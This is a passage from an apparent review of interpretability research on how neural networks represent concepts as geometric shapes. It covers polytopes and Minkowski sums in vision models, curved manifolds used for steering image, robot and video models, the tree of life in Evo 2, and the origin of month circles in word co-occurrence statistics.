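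The *Minkowski Representation Hypothesis* of Fel and colleagues is that an activation is a sum of convex mixtures, each from its own group of landmarks:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} \sum_j z_{ij}\,a_{ij}, \qquad z_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j z_{ij} = 1.$$

Here $S$ is the small set of groups active for this patch, $a_{ij}$ is landmark $j$ of group $i$, and $z_{ij}$ is its weight. A patch might be mostly "rabbit" among the animals, mostly "brown" among the colours and mostly "fluffy" among the textures.

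Attention produces sums of this form. Head $h$ computes a *value vector* $v_{hj}$ from each token $j$ and averages these vectors with weights $\alpha_{hj}$, which are positive and add up to 1. Its output therefore lies in the polytope whose corners are among the value vectors. The network then multiplies the output by a matrix $W_h$, which moves the corners but leaves the weights unchanged, and adds up the heads:

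$$y = \sum_h \sum_j \alpha_{hj}\,(W_h v_{hj}).$$

So the result lies in the Minkowski sum of the heads' polytopes.

For example, suppose one head's polytope is a triangle with "rabbit" at $(0,0)$, "fox" at $(4,0)$ and "cat" at $(0,4)$, and another head's polytope is a segment from "shade" at $(0,0)$ to "sunlight" at $(2,2)$. Their sum is the region the triangle sweeps out as it slides along the segment, a pentagon with corners at $(0,0)$, $(4,0)$, $(6,2)$, $(2,6)$ and $(0,4)$. A patch that is half rabbit, a quarter fox and a quarter cat is at $(1,1)$ in the triangle. Light halfway between shade and sunlight adds another $(1,1)$, so the activation is $(2,2)$.

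But a pure rabbit in full sunlight and an equal mixture of fox and cat in the shade are also at $(2,2)$, so we cannot tell from the activation alone which of these it represents. If the segment pointed into a third dimension instead, the sum would be a triangular prism, and each point in it would correspond to only one animal mixture and one level of light.

The groups can also be ambiguous. A rectangle is the sum of a horizontal and a vertical segment, but it is also the sum of two shorter horizontal segments and the same vertical one. Fel and colleagues therefore expect that recovering the groups will require attention weights and activations from earlier layers.

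The argument from attention does not establish the full hypothesis. A head computes new value vectors for each image, but a landmark such as "rabbit" has to be the same in every image. The residual stream also contains the outputs of MLPs, which are not averages of this kind. The heads' outputs need not fill the polytopes either. The paper proves that they would if a head could produce every possible set of attention weights, but a head in this version of DINOv2 compares tokens in only 64 dimensions, which is too few to produce every set of weights over 261 tokens.

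### How strong the evidence is

*Archetypal analysis* rebuilds each patch as a convex mixture of a few landmarks, which are themselves mixtures of real patches. With about ten landmarks per image, its error was lower than the SAE's, but the landmarks were specific to each image, while the SAE used one dictionary for all images. Ten points also span at most nine dimensions, so PCA with nine components would do at least as well. The result is good evidence that the patches of one image occupy few dimensions, but weak evidence about whether they form a flat-sided region.

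The researchers also moved in a straight line from one patch's activation to another's and found that the path soon left the region where real activations lie. A path made of short hops between neighbouring activations necessarily stayed close to the data, because each hop begins and ends at a real activation. They regard this as support for their hypothesis, because moving through several polytopes can produce a bent path. But a Minkowski sum of convex shapes is itself convex, so if activations filled such a sum, the straight path between two of them would have stayed inside the region. The result fits better with a curved surface, or with many small polytopes of which each patch uses only a few.

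Finally, the landmarks fell into groups that tended to be active together, as the hypothesis predicts. The researchers sorted the landmarks by cluster before plotting them, which would make any grouping look clearer. They describe all three results as compatible with the hypothesis rather than proof of it.

If the hypothesis is right, the strength of a concept is how close the activation is to a landmark, not how far it extends along a direction. Ordinary steering can push an activation along a direction without limit, but steering towards a landmark would move it straight to that point and stop, because going further would leave the region. Fel and colleagues suggest this could explain why steering with SAE latents often stops helping, or does harm, when researchers push too far. Any bounded shape, including a ring, would have the same effect.

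### Blocks for parts and lighting

*Structuring Sparsity*, the Goodfire paper that found one block for all curve orientations in InceptionV1, also applied block-sparse featurizers to DINOv3, Meta's successor to DINOv2. Many blocks followed the parts of an object. In Fel, Kowal and Byun's *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, one block covers an arch from foot to top, in both viaducts and churches. Another covers a hand holding something, from wrist to fingertips.

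Unlike arches and hands, lighting has a measured coordinate to check a block against, because a renderer can set it exactly. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D models, including a bunny, a cow and a teapot, while moving the sun around each and raising it from 15° to 90° above the horizon. They then ranked the blocks by how closely each block's contribution followed the lighting across all twelve models. Of the two blocks that stood out, one followed the amount of sunlight reaching the object, and its strength matched the true curve at every height of the sun. The other followed the amount of cast shadow. Both were active on all twelve objects.

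The researchers chose these blocks because the blocks followed the lighting in the same renders, so a close match is less surprising than it would be on new objects. Still, a block that responded to the shape of the teapot would have failed the test on the cow. The match for sunlight is with the block's overall strength, a single number, so it does not show that the representation is curved. Fel and colleagues expect an SAE to split the same lighting among many latents, but they compared the block only with the renderer, not with an SAE.

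The researchers compared blocks with SAE latents as detectors of ImageNet classes. For each class, they picked the single block or latent that best separated its images from the rest and scored it by F1, which is high only when a detector finds most of the right images and few wrong ones. Blocks scored higher than latents at every level of sparsity, and larger blocks did better. But the comparison favours blocks, because the researchers used the class labels to fit the best direction inside each block, while a latent has only one direction. With the same number of active units, four-dimensional blocks also provide four times as many numbers.

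Blocks also produced smoother maps. With 64 units active per patch, the maps for four-dimensional blocks varied about a fifth as much between neighbouring patches as those for single latents. This is consistent with a block staying active across a whole object while its coordinates change from part to part.

### Walking through pretzels

Fel and colleagues also ran an experiment that changed what a network does, unlike those above. They used Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), an image generator from Stability AI, and found a block of 16 dimensions that was active for pretzels. They then prompted SDXL for a picture of a pretzel and, for four steps of generation, held the block at a value chosen from real activations. Different values gave pretzels with different twists and braids.

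In a second experiment, they fitted a *Kohonen map* to the activations in each block, using blocks that represent hats, men and cups of coffee. A Kohonen map is a flexible grid that bends to follow a cloud of points while keeping neighbouring grid points close together. They then generated an image for each grid point. Hats from neighbouring points had similar brims, crowns and orientations, and neighbouring cups had similar milk patterns and spoon positions. Neither axis of the grid had a clear meaning by itself, which the researchers take as a sign that a block is not just a pair of separate one-dimensional concepts.

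The images show that the blocks affect the output, but the prompt had already asked for a pretzel or a hat, so the blocks determined only which variety appeared. The researchers also did not measure image quality or compare the grid with straight-line steering. The colour experiments on FLUX.1 were more precise, because the image could be checked against a target hue.

### Flat regions or curved surfaces

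Both accounts use a Minkowski sum, but *Structuring Sparsity*, following Bhalla and colleagues, sums curved manifolds instead of polytopes. Both predict that a concept can vary in several dimensions, that one latent will capture only part of it, and that steering too far will push activations outside their natural range. If sunlight is represented along a straight segment from dark to bright, the two accounts describe it identically.

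Convex regions and curved surfaces differ in where averages fall. If two pretzels correspond to points in a convex region, the point halfway between them is also in the region and should give a natural pretzel too. If the points are on a curved surface, the halfway point may lie off the surface, as it does on the weekday ring.

Under the convex account, activations can still form a near-circle if only neighbouring landmarks mix. With 20 landmarks, they form a 20-sided polygon that departs from the circle by at most 1.2% of the circle's radius. Shape alone can't distinguish the two in noisy activations, so we would have to test whether the corners have a special role in the network.

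In SDXL, researchers could set the pretzel block's activation to the average of two distant activations, then compare the resulting image with one generated from the point on the fitted grid nearest to that average. Goodfire's descriptions are consistent with either result. *Structuring Sparsity* describes the activations in an SDXL block as a curved manifold that does not fill a flat plane, while Fel, Kowal and Byun describe DINOv3 activations as dense clouds and treat the whole region as the concept.

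The accounts also differ on whether one layer's activations are enough to separate the parts of the sum. *Structuring Sparsity* assumes that each part has its own small subspace that overlaps little with the others, as in the prism. *Into the Rabbit Hull* allows the parts to share directions, as in the pentagon, where a rabbit in sunlight and a fox–cat mixture in shade fall on the same point. The lighting experiment favours separate subspaces, at least for lighting, because a block tracked the sun across all twelve objects. It could not have done so if DINOv3 mixed light with identity as thoroughly as the pentagon does.

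## Simulated worlds, robots, genomes and 3D objects

A simulator records where a car or a robot arm is at every moment, so researchers can compare the shape of the activations with the true state of the simulated world. They have no such exact reference for how different two pretzels are. For genomes, they can use biologists' estimates of how distantly thousands of species are related.

### A car in a valley

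Wurgaft and colleagues tried manifold steering on a video model trained on *mountain car*, a standard exercise in which a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The network receives a picture and an action (push left, push right or do nothing) and predicts the next picture. An encoder compresses the picture into 64 numbers, a recurrent unit combines these with the action and its memory of earlier steps, and a decoder outputs the change from one picture to the next.

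The researchers recorded the encoder's activations during 100 runs, averaged them within narrow ranges of the car's position, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. Positions lie in order along this curve. It bends so much that its ends almost meet, so the activation for a car at the left wall is close to the one for a car at the goal on the right.

They then moved the activation in 20 steps from a position near the bottom of the valley to one near the goal. Along the curve, the predicted pictures showed the car driving smoothly up the hill. Along a straight line, the car blurred, then jumped to its destination. Goodfire points out that some straight paths run into a different part of the curve, where the model draws the car at the corresponding position. Unlike the weekday ring, this curve gives sensible intermediate outputs, such as a car halfway up the hill.

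The paper's correlations add little evidence beyond the pictures. Distances along the activation curve correlated at 0.99 with distances between the model's "output distributions" over positions, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. But Wurgaft and colleagues calculated these distributions from the activation itself, not from the predicted pictures, by measuring how close it lay to the average activation for each position. A close match was therefore almost guaranteed.

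As with Haiku's character count, a linear probe predicted the car's position well (an $R^2$ of about 0.95) even though the positions lie on a curve.

### What a robot policy represents

*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a Goodfire study from October, gives a formal definition of such shapes. A *vision-language-action model* receives camera images and a written instruction and controls a robot. To find the shape of one quantity $z_i$, such as the angle of the wrist, the researchers hold everything else in the scene at fixed values $c$ and average the activations $a$ at each value $v$:

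$$\varphi_i(v; c) = \mathbb{E}\left[a \mid z_i = v,\ \text{everything else} = c\right].$$

The concept's *realised geometry* is the set of points that $\varphi_i$ traces as $v$ changes. In the paper's example, the activation for a value $t$ is $(t, \cos t, \sin t)$. A probe can recover $t$ perfectly from the first coordinate, but the activations form a helix, so the required steering direction changes with $t$.

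The study's main subject is MolmoBot, which has two parts. A vision-language model reads the images and the instruction, and an "action expert" also receives the joint angles and generates the arm's movements. The researchers examined seven quantities but edited the activations for only two.

| Quantity | Shape of the activations | Effect of editing them |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the gripper | Nearly undistorted copy of 3D space | Not tested |
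| Position of the target object | Nearly undistorted copy of 3D space | Not tested |
| Distance to the target | Two nearly perpendicular directions | Not tested |
| Contact with the target | Two groups along one direction | Not tested |
| Phase of the task | Four clusters | Not tested |
| Angle of the wrist | Open arc | The wrist turns the opposite way |
| Gripper open or closed | Two clouds along one main axis | The gripper command flips |

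The flat copies of 3D space call for some caution because the researchers found them in subspaces they had selected with linear probes for the three coordinates. An accurate probe of this kind produces a nearly flat copy however the activations vary in other directions, as the helix example shows.

Distance is the most surprising case, because the network appears to represent this single number along different directions at near and far range. A robot needs to know distance only roughly during the approach, but to within a centimetre at the grasp. A linear probe fitted to distances below 15 cm and another fitted to distances of 15–70 cm had a cosine similarity of 0.04. On artificial activations that stored distance along one direction, the same procedure gave 0.92. The low cosine is weak evidence by itself, because two copies of the same probe, fitted to different halves of the data, reached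 only about 0.18. Erasing directions was a better test. When the researchers removed 32 directions that carried far distances, the far probe's $R^2$ fell from 0.84 to almost zero, while the near probe still scored 0.71. Removing the near directions had the opposite effect. A plot of the two probes' readings against each other forms an L, with one arm for the approach and the other for the grasp.

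The wrist can turn from −172.8° to 172.8°, so its two extreme positions are only about 14° apart, but the action expert's activations for them lie at opposite ends of an open arc. The paper attributes this to the joint's physical limits, but the input format explains it at least as well, because the action expert receives the angle as a plain number that does not wrap around. When the researchers overrode the limit and turned the wrist through a full circle, the camera images returned to where they began. The activations of the vision-language model, which receives only images and text, also returned to their starting point, but the action expert's did not.

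To edit the angle, the researchers trained a small autoencoder to map the arc onto a circle, rotated the point there and mapped it back. For each degree they added, the robot's next movement turned the wrist about a third of a degree in the opposite direction. When they kept the edit in place throughout, the wrist turned back by 1.0–1.3 times the added angle. The edit changed the policy's estimate of where the wrist was, so the policy corrected an error that did not exist. This is good evidence that MolmoBot uses its representation of the angle.

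They used an optimiser to find changes to the activation that reversed the gripper's command without moving the arm. About 70% of the variance in these changes lay along one direction, which ran between the natural activations for "open" and those for "closed". Steering along that direction alone reversed the command but also moved the arm.

The study repeated four of the analyses with recordings of real robots, on MolmoBot and two other models, $\pi_{0.5}$ and MolmoAct2. The recordings lacked the true distance to the target, so the researchers used the distance to where the robot eventually closed its gripper. Using this substitute, they found the two codes for distance again in all three models. The wrist angle was the hardest quantity to read, and its results varied most between models.

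### The tree of life in Evo 2

Evo 2 is the Arc Institute's DNA model. According to *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2025), it was trained on 9.3 trillion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA, from all domains of life. It predicts each letter from those before it. Information about the species should improve these predictions, because species differ in how often particular combinations of letters appear in their DNA.

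Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025) tested whether closely related species produce similar activations in the model, using more than 2,400 species of bacteria with a known family tree. The evolutionary distance between two species is the total length of the branches connecting them, which reflects how much 120 of their genes differ. The same gene in two related species would give similar activations simply because the inputs were similar, so the study used random stretches of 4,000 letters, covering about 5% of each genome. It averaged the activations at layer 24 over the second half of each stretch.

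They then measured distance along the manifold in three steps:

1. Link each species to its 27 nearest neighbours by the angle between their activations. This was the smallest number that left no species cut off.
2. Find the shortest route through these links between each pair of species.
3. Add up the angles along the route.

The result rose roughly in proportion to evolutionary distance, except at the largest distances, where nearly all the pairs of species involved one order, the Mycoplasmatales, which have unusually small genomes and no cell walls. The researchers also trained a linear map to ten dimensions in which angles would match evolutionary distances. The correlation was 0.98 for species in the training data and about 0.9 for branches of the tree left out of training. These ten dimensions held about 70% of the variance, so much of the structure is flat, with some additional curvature.

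An attempt to reproduce the study, *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026), used 2,458 species and found the same pattern in a much weaker form. Its write-up lists the two sets of correlations with evolutionary distance:

| Distance between activations | Goodfire | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Direct (cosine), rank correlation | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Shortest route through neighbours | 0.78 | 0.38 |
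| Angle in the ten learned dimensions | 0.98 | 0.50 |

The write-up suggests that its species were less evenly spread over the tree, and it mentions five samples per genome. If each sample was a single stretch of 4,000 letters, the five covered far less than 5% of a typical bacterial genome, and the averages would have been noisier. The project took only four and a half days, so it does not refute the original result, but the strength of the fit depends on choices that Goodfire did not fully describe.

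Evo 2 may represent something that goes along with ancestry rather than ancestry itself. Random sampling removes the similarity between matching genes, but not the overall composition of a genome, which related species share. Goodfire found that counts of combinations of up to four DNA letters predicted the positions in the ten dimensions with a correlation of about 0.9. Nobody in either study edited the activations, so it is unknown whether Evo 2 uses the shape or whether a point between two species means anything, such as a common ancestor. Existing protein models consistently failed to recover an evolutionary tree on the benchmark in *Sequence Modeling Is Not Evolutionary Reasoning*.

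The branching tree in Evo 2 is a manifold only in a loose sense, because a fork still looks like a fork however far one zooms in.

### Features that are functions

In all these cases, an activation represents one value of a quantity, such as a position, an angle or a species. A model of the world may also need to represent a whole function. For example, a robot that has lost sight of a cup could represent how likely the cup is to be at each point on the table. In *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*, Yocum, Allen and colleagues (2026) use the term *feature field* for a feature whose value is a function over some space. Their examples are beliefs about where something is and estimates of how good each situation would be.

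To read a field, they extend the linear probe. An ordinary probe has one vector for a feature. A *linear field probe* has a vector $\Psi(z)$ for every point $z$ of the space, and the value of the field at $z$ is

$$f(x, z) = \langle x, \Psi(z) \rangle,$$

the dot product of that vector with the activation $x$. Together, the vectors $\Psi(z)$ form a shape, and Yocum and colleagues proved that this shape determines exactly which functions the network can represent linearly.

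For example, when the theorem is applied to a circle of possible angles, $\Psi(\theta) = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, every activation gives a function of the form $a\cos\theta + b\sin\theta$, which has one peak and one trough. No activation can represent "either 0° or 180°, but not 90°", because a high value at 0° forces a low one at 180°. Adding a second, faster wave to the shape makes it possible to use $\cos 2\theta$, which peaks at both angles. Ripples like those in Haiku's character counts and InceptionV1's curves could therefore let a network represent more complicated beliefs, as well as keep neighbouring values apart.

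Sarfati and colleagues used such a probe on the bell curves that Llama-3.2-1B infers from lists of numbers. They could estimate the vector for a mean of 350 from the vectors for 300 and 400 without further training. They point out that probes for cats, dogs and horses would not allow this, since nothing lies between those categories. But the probe's vectors are directions for reading the mean, so the shape they form can differ from the curve of the activations.

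### Three-dimensional objects in stripes

The shape of a solid object is also a function over space, since every point is either inside the object or outside it. The autoencoder Dora-VAE compresses each object into thousands of short vectors, each tied to one point on the object, and reconstructs the object as such a function. In *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with 512 latents on these vectors from 53,000 objects.

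Most latents responded to position along one axis, but each was active only within certain bands instead of growing steadily from left to right. The combination of active latents therefore encoded a point's position, although three numbers would be enough to store it.

Removing a latent also had abrupt effects. As the researchers gradually removed one that marked points towards one end of an axis, parts of the object vanished and reappeared elsewhere instead of sliding there. When they replaced one latent with another for the same axis, parts moved to a different region but kept their local shape. They also carried out 848,000 removals in steps of 5% and measured the reconstruction error. The error typically changed little at first, then rose quickly and levelled off. The rise was sharper for latents that mattered more to the reconstruction.

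Miao and colleagues conclude that the model stores features as discrete states. They suggest that training shapes a latent's direction mostly through cases where the latent is strongly active, and keeps its activity away from the steep part of the curve. They tested only one model and call for the same experiments on others.

This is a more serious counterexample than the seven weekday states, because points on an object can lie anywhere. But three features of the experiment could produce similar results from a continuous representation:

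- **The input.** Dora-VAE receives coordinates as a positional encoding, which normally consists of sines and cosines at several frequencies. A latent that is active whenever such a wave exceeds a threshold is active in evenly spaced stripes, even though the wave is smooth.
- **The error measure.** If the output changed in proportion to the fraction removed, the squared error after removing a tenth would be only 1% of the final error. At the other end, a part that has already vanished cannot vanish further. Together these effects give an S-shaped curve, though not necessarily one as steep as those measured.
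- **The SAE.** SAEs tend to tile smooth curves, so it takes a group of latents to reconstruct the whole shape, as Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry* points out. Miao and colleagues mostly studied latents one at a time.

Removing one latent also moves an activation in a straight line. In the mountain-car model, moving activations in straight lines made the car blur and jump, even though its position lay on a continuous curve. Parts that disappear and reappear are therefore not enough to show that the states are discrete.

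### What separates the two kinds of case

The evidence is mixed on whether discrete quantities produce separate clusters and continuous ones produce curves. MolmoBot fits this pattern, since it represents the gripper as two clouds and the wrist as an arc. But the sampling could also explain the difference, because the gripper data came from ordinary tasks, in which a gripper is usually either open or closed, and the wrist data came from a deliberate sweep through every angle. Dora-VAE does not fit the pattern if Miao and colleagues are right.

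The format of the input also matters, since the same wrist gave an open arc in one half of MolmoBot and a nearly closed curve in the other. The output may matter as well, because predicting the next picture requires the car's exact position, while Dora-VAE's reconstruction only classifies each point as inside or outside the object.

The methods also differ too much for a clean comparison. Wurgaft and colleagues averaged activations by position and drew a smooth curve through the averages, which will look continuous almost regardless of what lies between them. Miao and colleagues used an SAE, which breaks curves into pieces. Swapping the methods would help. Researchers could slide a small part of an object along one axis, record Dora-VAE's vectors at each step, and steer along the resulting curve. If the part slid smoothly, the stripes would come from the SAE and not from the model's own representation.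 Researchers could also train an SAE on the mountain-car encoder and remove its latents one by one. If the car then jumped, jumps like those in Dora-VAE would not require discrete states.

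## Why these shapes arise

Some of these shapes come directly from the training data. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derived the circle of months from one regularity in ordinary writing. How often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them, so January and February appear together about as often as November and December.

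### From word counts to a circle

The proof covers word embeddings. Algorithms such as word2vec give each word one vector and learn only from which words appear near each other. Let $P_i$ be the frequency of word $i$, and $P_{ij}$ the frequency with which words $i$ and $j$ appear close together. These algorithms in effect work from the table

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)}.$$

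The table entry $M_{ij}$ is zero if words $i$ and $j$ occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they occur together more often. Training adjusts the word vectors so that their dot products match the table as closely as possible: $w_i \cdot w_j \approx M_{ij}$.

An eigenvector of $M$ is a list of numbers, one per word, that multiplication by $M$ only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The best $d$-dimensional vectors take their coordinates from the $d$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue.

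Now take only the part of the table for the twelve months, and suppose that each entry depends only on the interval $a$ between two months, so that it equals $C(a)$. Each row is then the row above it shifted by one place, which makes the matrix *circulant*. Multiplying it by the list $\cos(2\pi kj/12)$, where $j$ is the month and $k$ a whole number, gives

$$\sum_a C(a)\cos\frac{2\pi k(j+a)}{12} = \cos\frac{2\pi kj}{12}\sum_a C(a)\cos\frac{2\pi ka}{12} - \sin\frac{2\pi kj}{12}\sum_a C(a)\sin\frac{2\pi ka}{12}.$$

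The last sum is zero, because intervals of $a$ and $-a$ have the same $C$ but opposite sines. So the cosine list is an eigenvector, with eigenvalue

$$\lambda_k = \sum_a C(a)\cos\frac{2\pi ka}{12}.$$

The sine list has the same eigenvalue. Together, the two place month $j$ on a circle at an angle of $k \times 30° \times j$. With $k=1$, the months go around the circle in calendar order. With $k=0$, every month gets the same number, and PCA removes this constant part when it subtracts the average.

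An invented year of six equally common months makes this easy to check. Suppose a month appears 10 times with itself, 6 times with each neighbour, 3 times with each month two places away and twice with the opposite month:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 10&6&3&2&3&6\\ 6&10&6&3&2&3\\ 3&6&10&6&3&2\\ 2&3&6&10&6&3\\ 3&2&3&6&10&6\\ 6&3&2&3&6&10 \end{pmatrix}$$

Converting these counts to $M$ would change the eigenvalues but not the eigenvectors, since the matrix would still be circulant. The cosine list for $k=1$ is $(1, 0.5, -0.5, -1, -0.5, 0.5)$. Multiplying it by the first row gives $10+3-1.5-2-1.5+3 = 11$, and by the second row 5.5, so the matrix multiplies the list by 11, which is its eigenvalue. The other eigenvalues are 30 for the constant list, 3 for the pair with $k=2$, and 2 for $k=3$, which has only a cosine. Without the constant, the $k=1$ pair that forms the calendar circle accounts for 22 of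 the remaining 30 units of variance, or 73%.

The months form a calendar circle because their co-occurrence falls gradually with the interval between them, which favours slow waves. Symmetry alone would not make this circle the most prominent ring. If neighbouring months appeared together twice and opposite months 6 times, the eigenvalue would be 3 for $k=1$ and 11 for $k=2$, so the most prominent ring would put opposite months on the same point. Faster waves are still present in the real data. The third component rises and falls twice a year, so in three dimensions the months trace a saddle shape like a Pringle crisp.

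### Years and ripples

Years do not wrap around. Their table still has the same value all along each diagonal, but the earliest years have no neighbours on one side and the latest have none on the other. Karkada and colleagues solved this case for co-occurrence that decays exponentially, $C(a) = e^{-a/\sigma}$, where $\sigma$ sets how fast it decays. The components are still waves, but they no longer come in equal pairs or complete a whole number of cycles. Their amplitudes are

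$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2 k_n^2}},$$

where $k_n$ is the frequency of the $n$th wave, so slower waves are larger. The first component rises through most of the period and the second is an arch, so a plot of the two looks like a horseshoe. The later components add ripples.

This also explains why linear probes can read a year from a curve. A sum of waves can approximate a straight line, so a probe can recover the date by weighting the components, and each extra component makes the estimate more precise.

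The ripples in Claude 3.5 Haiku's character counts must have a different cause, because the count is not a word and has no co-occurrence table. The mathematics is similar, though, because in both cases the similarity between two items depends mainly on the distance between them. Gurnee and colleagues note that researchers had already seen the same ripples in the vectors GPT-2 learned for token positions. PCA's phantom oscillations also look much the same, so ripples alone are weak evidence of what a network is doing.

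### How well the theory fits

Karkada and colleagues tested their predictions on word embeddings built from 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and on the activations of Gemma 2 2B. In both, the months formed the predicted loop, and the years from 1700 to 2020 formed the predicted rippled curve. For the 48 contiguous US states, the leading components varied slowly across the map, much as they would if co-occurrence depended only on distance.

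The departures from the theory have plausible causes. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss those years. "May" is out of place among the months in the word embeddings because it is also a verb, but in Gemma it moves to its expected position over successive layers if the prompt makes clear that it is a month. Gemma also produces similar activations for 1735 and 1835 because it processes years digit by digit.

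Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, measured the fit for months on a smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million words. Averages by the interval between months explained 87% of the variation in the co-occurrence table. The average cosine similarity between a month's predicted and actual position was 0.96, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the month names.

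The proof also extends to other symmetries. In 371 Bach chorales, transposing or inverting both chords in a pair has little effect on how often they occur together, and the theory then predicts the circle of fifths, a standard diagram of harmony. For stars, the relevant symmetry is rotation of the sky. Activations for 188 stars and constellations in Mistral Large 2, a language model with 123 billion parameters, contained the predicted sphere and faster waves over it.

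The textual evidence for the stars is weaker. Storan and colleagues found no relation between co-occurrence and position in the sky in general Wikipedia text, so they used the four astronomy books, out of 24, that did show a relation.

Nobody has proved that the theory applies to the context-dependent activations in language models. One reason to expect it to carry over is that language models seem to learn simple statistics first. *Context Staircase* (2026) predicts this order for token embeddings and reports it in a transformer with 0.7 billion parameters. Another reason, suggested by *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), is that the average pattern of attention between words correlates strongly with how often they occur together.

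### Removing the months' own counts

If the circle came only from how often months appear with one another, it should vanish without that information. Karkada and colleagues describe their test as removing every sentence in which two months occur together. In practice they edited the table, setting the entry for every pair of months to zero, the value for unrelated words. The months still formed a circle in the right order in embeddings with 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words. (They left "May" out of the PCA.)

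The circle remains because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often with December than with August, while "beach" and "hurricane" appear more often with August. December and January therefore have similar rows in the table even if they never appear together. Embeddings with enough dimensions to match every entry would reproduce the edited zeros, but compressed embeddings have to rely on patterns that many words share.

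Karkada and colleagues formalise this with a hidden variable $t$, the time of year. Each seasonal word $i$ has a favourite time $t_i$, and its frequency at time $t$ is

$$P(i \mid t) = P_i\,\big(1 + g(t - t_i)\big),$$

where $g$ is largest at zero and averages to zero over the year. If words depend on one another only through the season, averaging over the year gives

$$P_{ij} = P_i P_j\,\big(1 + K(t_i - t_j)\big),$$

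where $K$ depends only on the gap between the two favourite times. The symmetry that the first proof assumed is now a consequence. The leading eigenvalues also grow with the number of seasonal words, while the edit affects only $12 \times 12 = 144$ entries, so with enough seasonal words it barely changes the result.

A smaller experiment supports this. The embeddings recovered the order of the months from a table of only the twelve months and ten seasonal words, again with no information about pairs of months. The researchers had picked the seasonal words by how their vectors related to those of the months, which makes the success less surprising. But the method failed when the words "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words, so it doesn't recover the order from just any words.

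### Overlap that helps

In the standard picture of superposition, overlap between features is noise that a threshold has to remove, as in the pentagon of five features. Prieto and colleagues argue that this holds only when features are mostly unrelated. They trained a small autoencoder on lists of which of 10,000 common words appear in a stretch of Wikipedia text. It compresses each list $x$ into $m$ numbers and reconstructs word $i$ as

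$$\hat{x}_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\,x_j + b_i\Big).$$

The first term is the word's own signal, and the sum is the interference from other words. If "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, giving them overlapping directions lets each help reconstruct the other. "Christmas" by itself was reconstructed at only 0.2 of its correct strength, and interference from the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained it. When all the months are present, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel, so a list of months does not falsely produce it.

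As an idealised example, suppose the twelve months always vary together as a single smooth wave around the calendar. Two dimensions are then enough to reconstruct all twelve, with the months' directions arranged in a circle. Each direction has a squared length of only 1/6, so each month contributes a sixth of its own reconstruction and the other eleven contribute the rest.

*Weight decay*, a common training penalty on the sum of the squared weights, favors short vectors. Filtering out noise requires a vector of length about 1 for each feature, so this sum is about 10,000 for 10,000 words. Sharing directions in $m$ dimensions reduces it to $m$. With 200 dimensions, related words formed clear clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay restored them.

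The months formed a circle in an autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions. PCA on the raw word lists gave the same circle without any training, which supports Karkada and colleagues' explanation. With enough dimensions, however, the months' directions become perpendicular and the circle disappears. This takes more dimensions for the Roman numerals I to X than for the months.

Overlap is therefore sometimes useful and sometimes noise, even for the same word. Related words strengthen the signal for "Beatles" when it is in the text, and the ReLU suppresses that signal when they appear without it. In one autoencoder with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 needed the non-linear filter. Prieto and colleagues do not have a full mathematical account of when each mechanism dominates, and their model, which stores lists of words, is far simpler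 than a language model.

Some circles cannot come from correlations. In Prieto and colleagues' version of the modular addition task, each pair of numbers appears only once, so the text-like statistics that produce the month circle are absent. The network still learns circles, because it needs cosines and sines to add. Its accuracy was 94% when only the cosine and sine directions were kept and 3% when they were removed. Comparing a shape with the correlations in the training data can therefore help identify where the shape came from.

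### When distance along the curve means something

Even a correctly ordered curve may stretch some parts of a concept and squeeze others. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) asked when distance along the curve matches distance between the values. They define a feature as a set of values with a distance between them, such as the dates of the year with the number of days from one to another. They assume that each value has its own direction, which changes continuously with the value. They also assume that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity of two directions equals $g(d^2)$, where $d$ is the distance between the values and $g$ is a smooth function that decreases at zero.

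The result follows from the geometry of unit vectors. The squared distance between two of them is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so for a small step,

$$\lVert u - v\rVert^2 = 2 - 2g(d^2) \approx -2g'(0)\,d^2.$$

Every small step along the curve is therefore $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}$ times as long as the step between the values, and because the steps add up, whole paths are stretched by the same factor. For the five-dimensional rippled curve used earlier to explain Haiku's character counts, the factor is $\sqrt{2}$, so neighbouring counts were 0.059 apart instead of the plain circle's 0.042. Similarity between distant points on that curve falls and then rises again, but the result still holds because the assumption concerns only nearby points.

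Modell and colleagues tested the theory with the same kind of shortest-route measure that Goodfire used for species in Evo 2. In an OpenAI text embedding model, the length of the route between two dates correlated at 0.97 with the number of days between them. Colour names formed a loop in the order of the colour wheel, but the evidence that distances matched those on the wheel was weak.

In GPT-2 small, the years of the twentieth century were in almost perfect order, but recent years were further apart than earlier ones. The distances fitted well, with a correlation of 0.99, once the researchers replaced each year with the logarithm of its distance from 2019, when OpenAI released the model. On that scale, 1990 to 1999 is nearly five times as long as 1900 to 1909. The researchers chose this scale after a plain scale of years had failed, so it needs a test on another model. The logarithmic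 scale also conflicts with the simplest form of Karkada and colleagues' theory, in which every one-year step has the same length.

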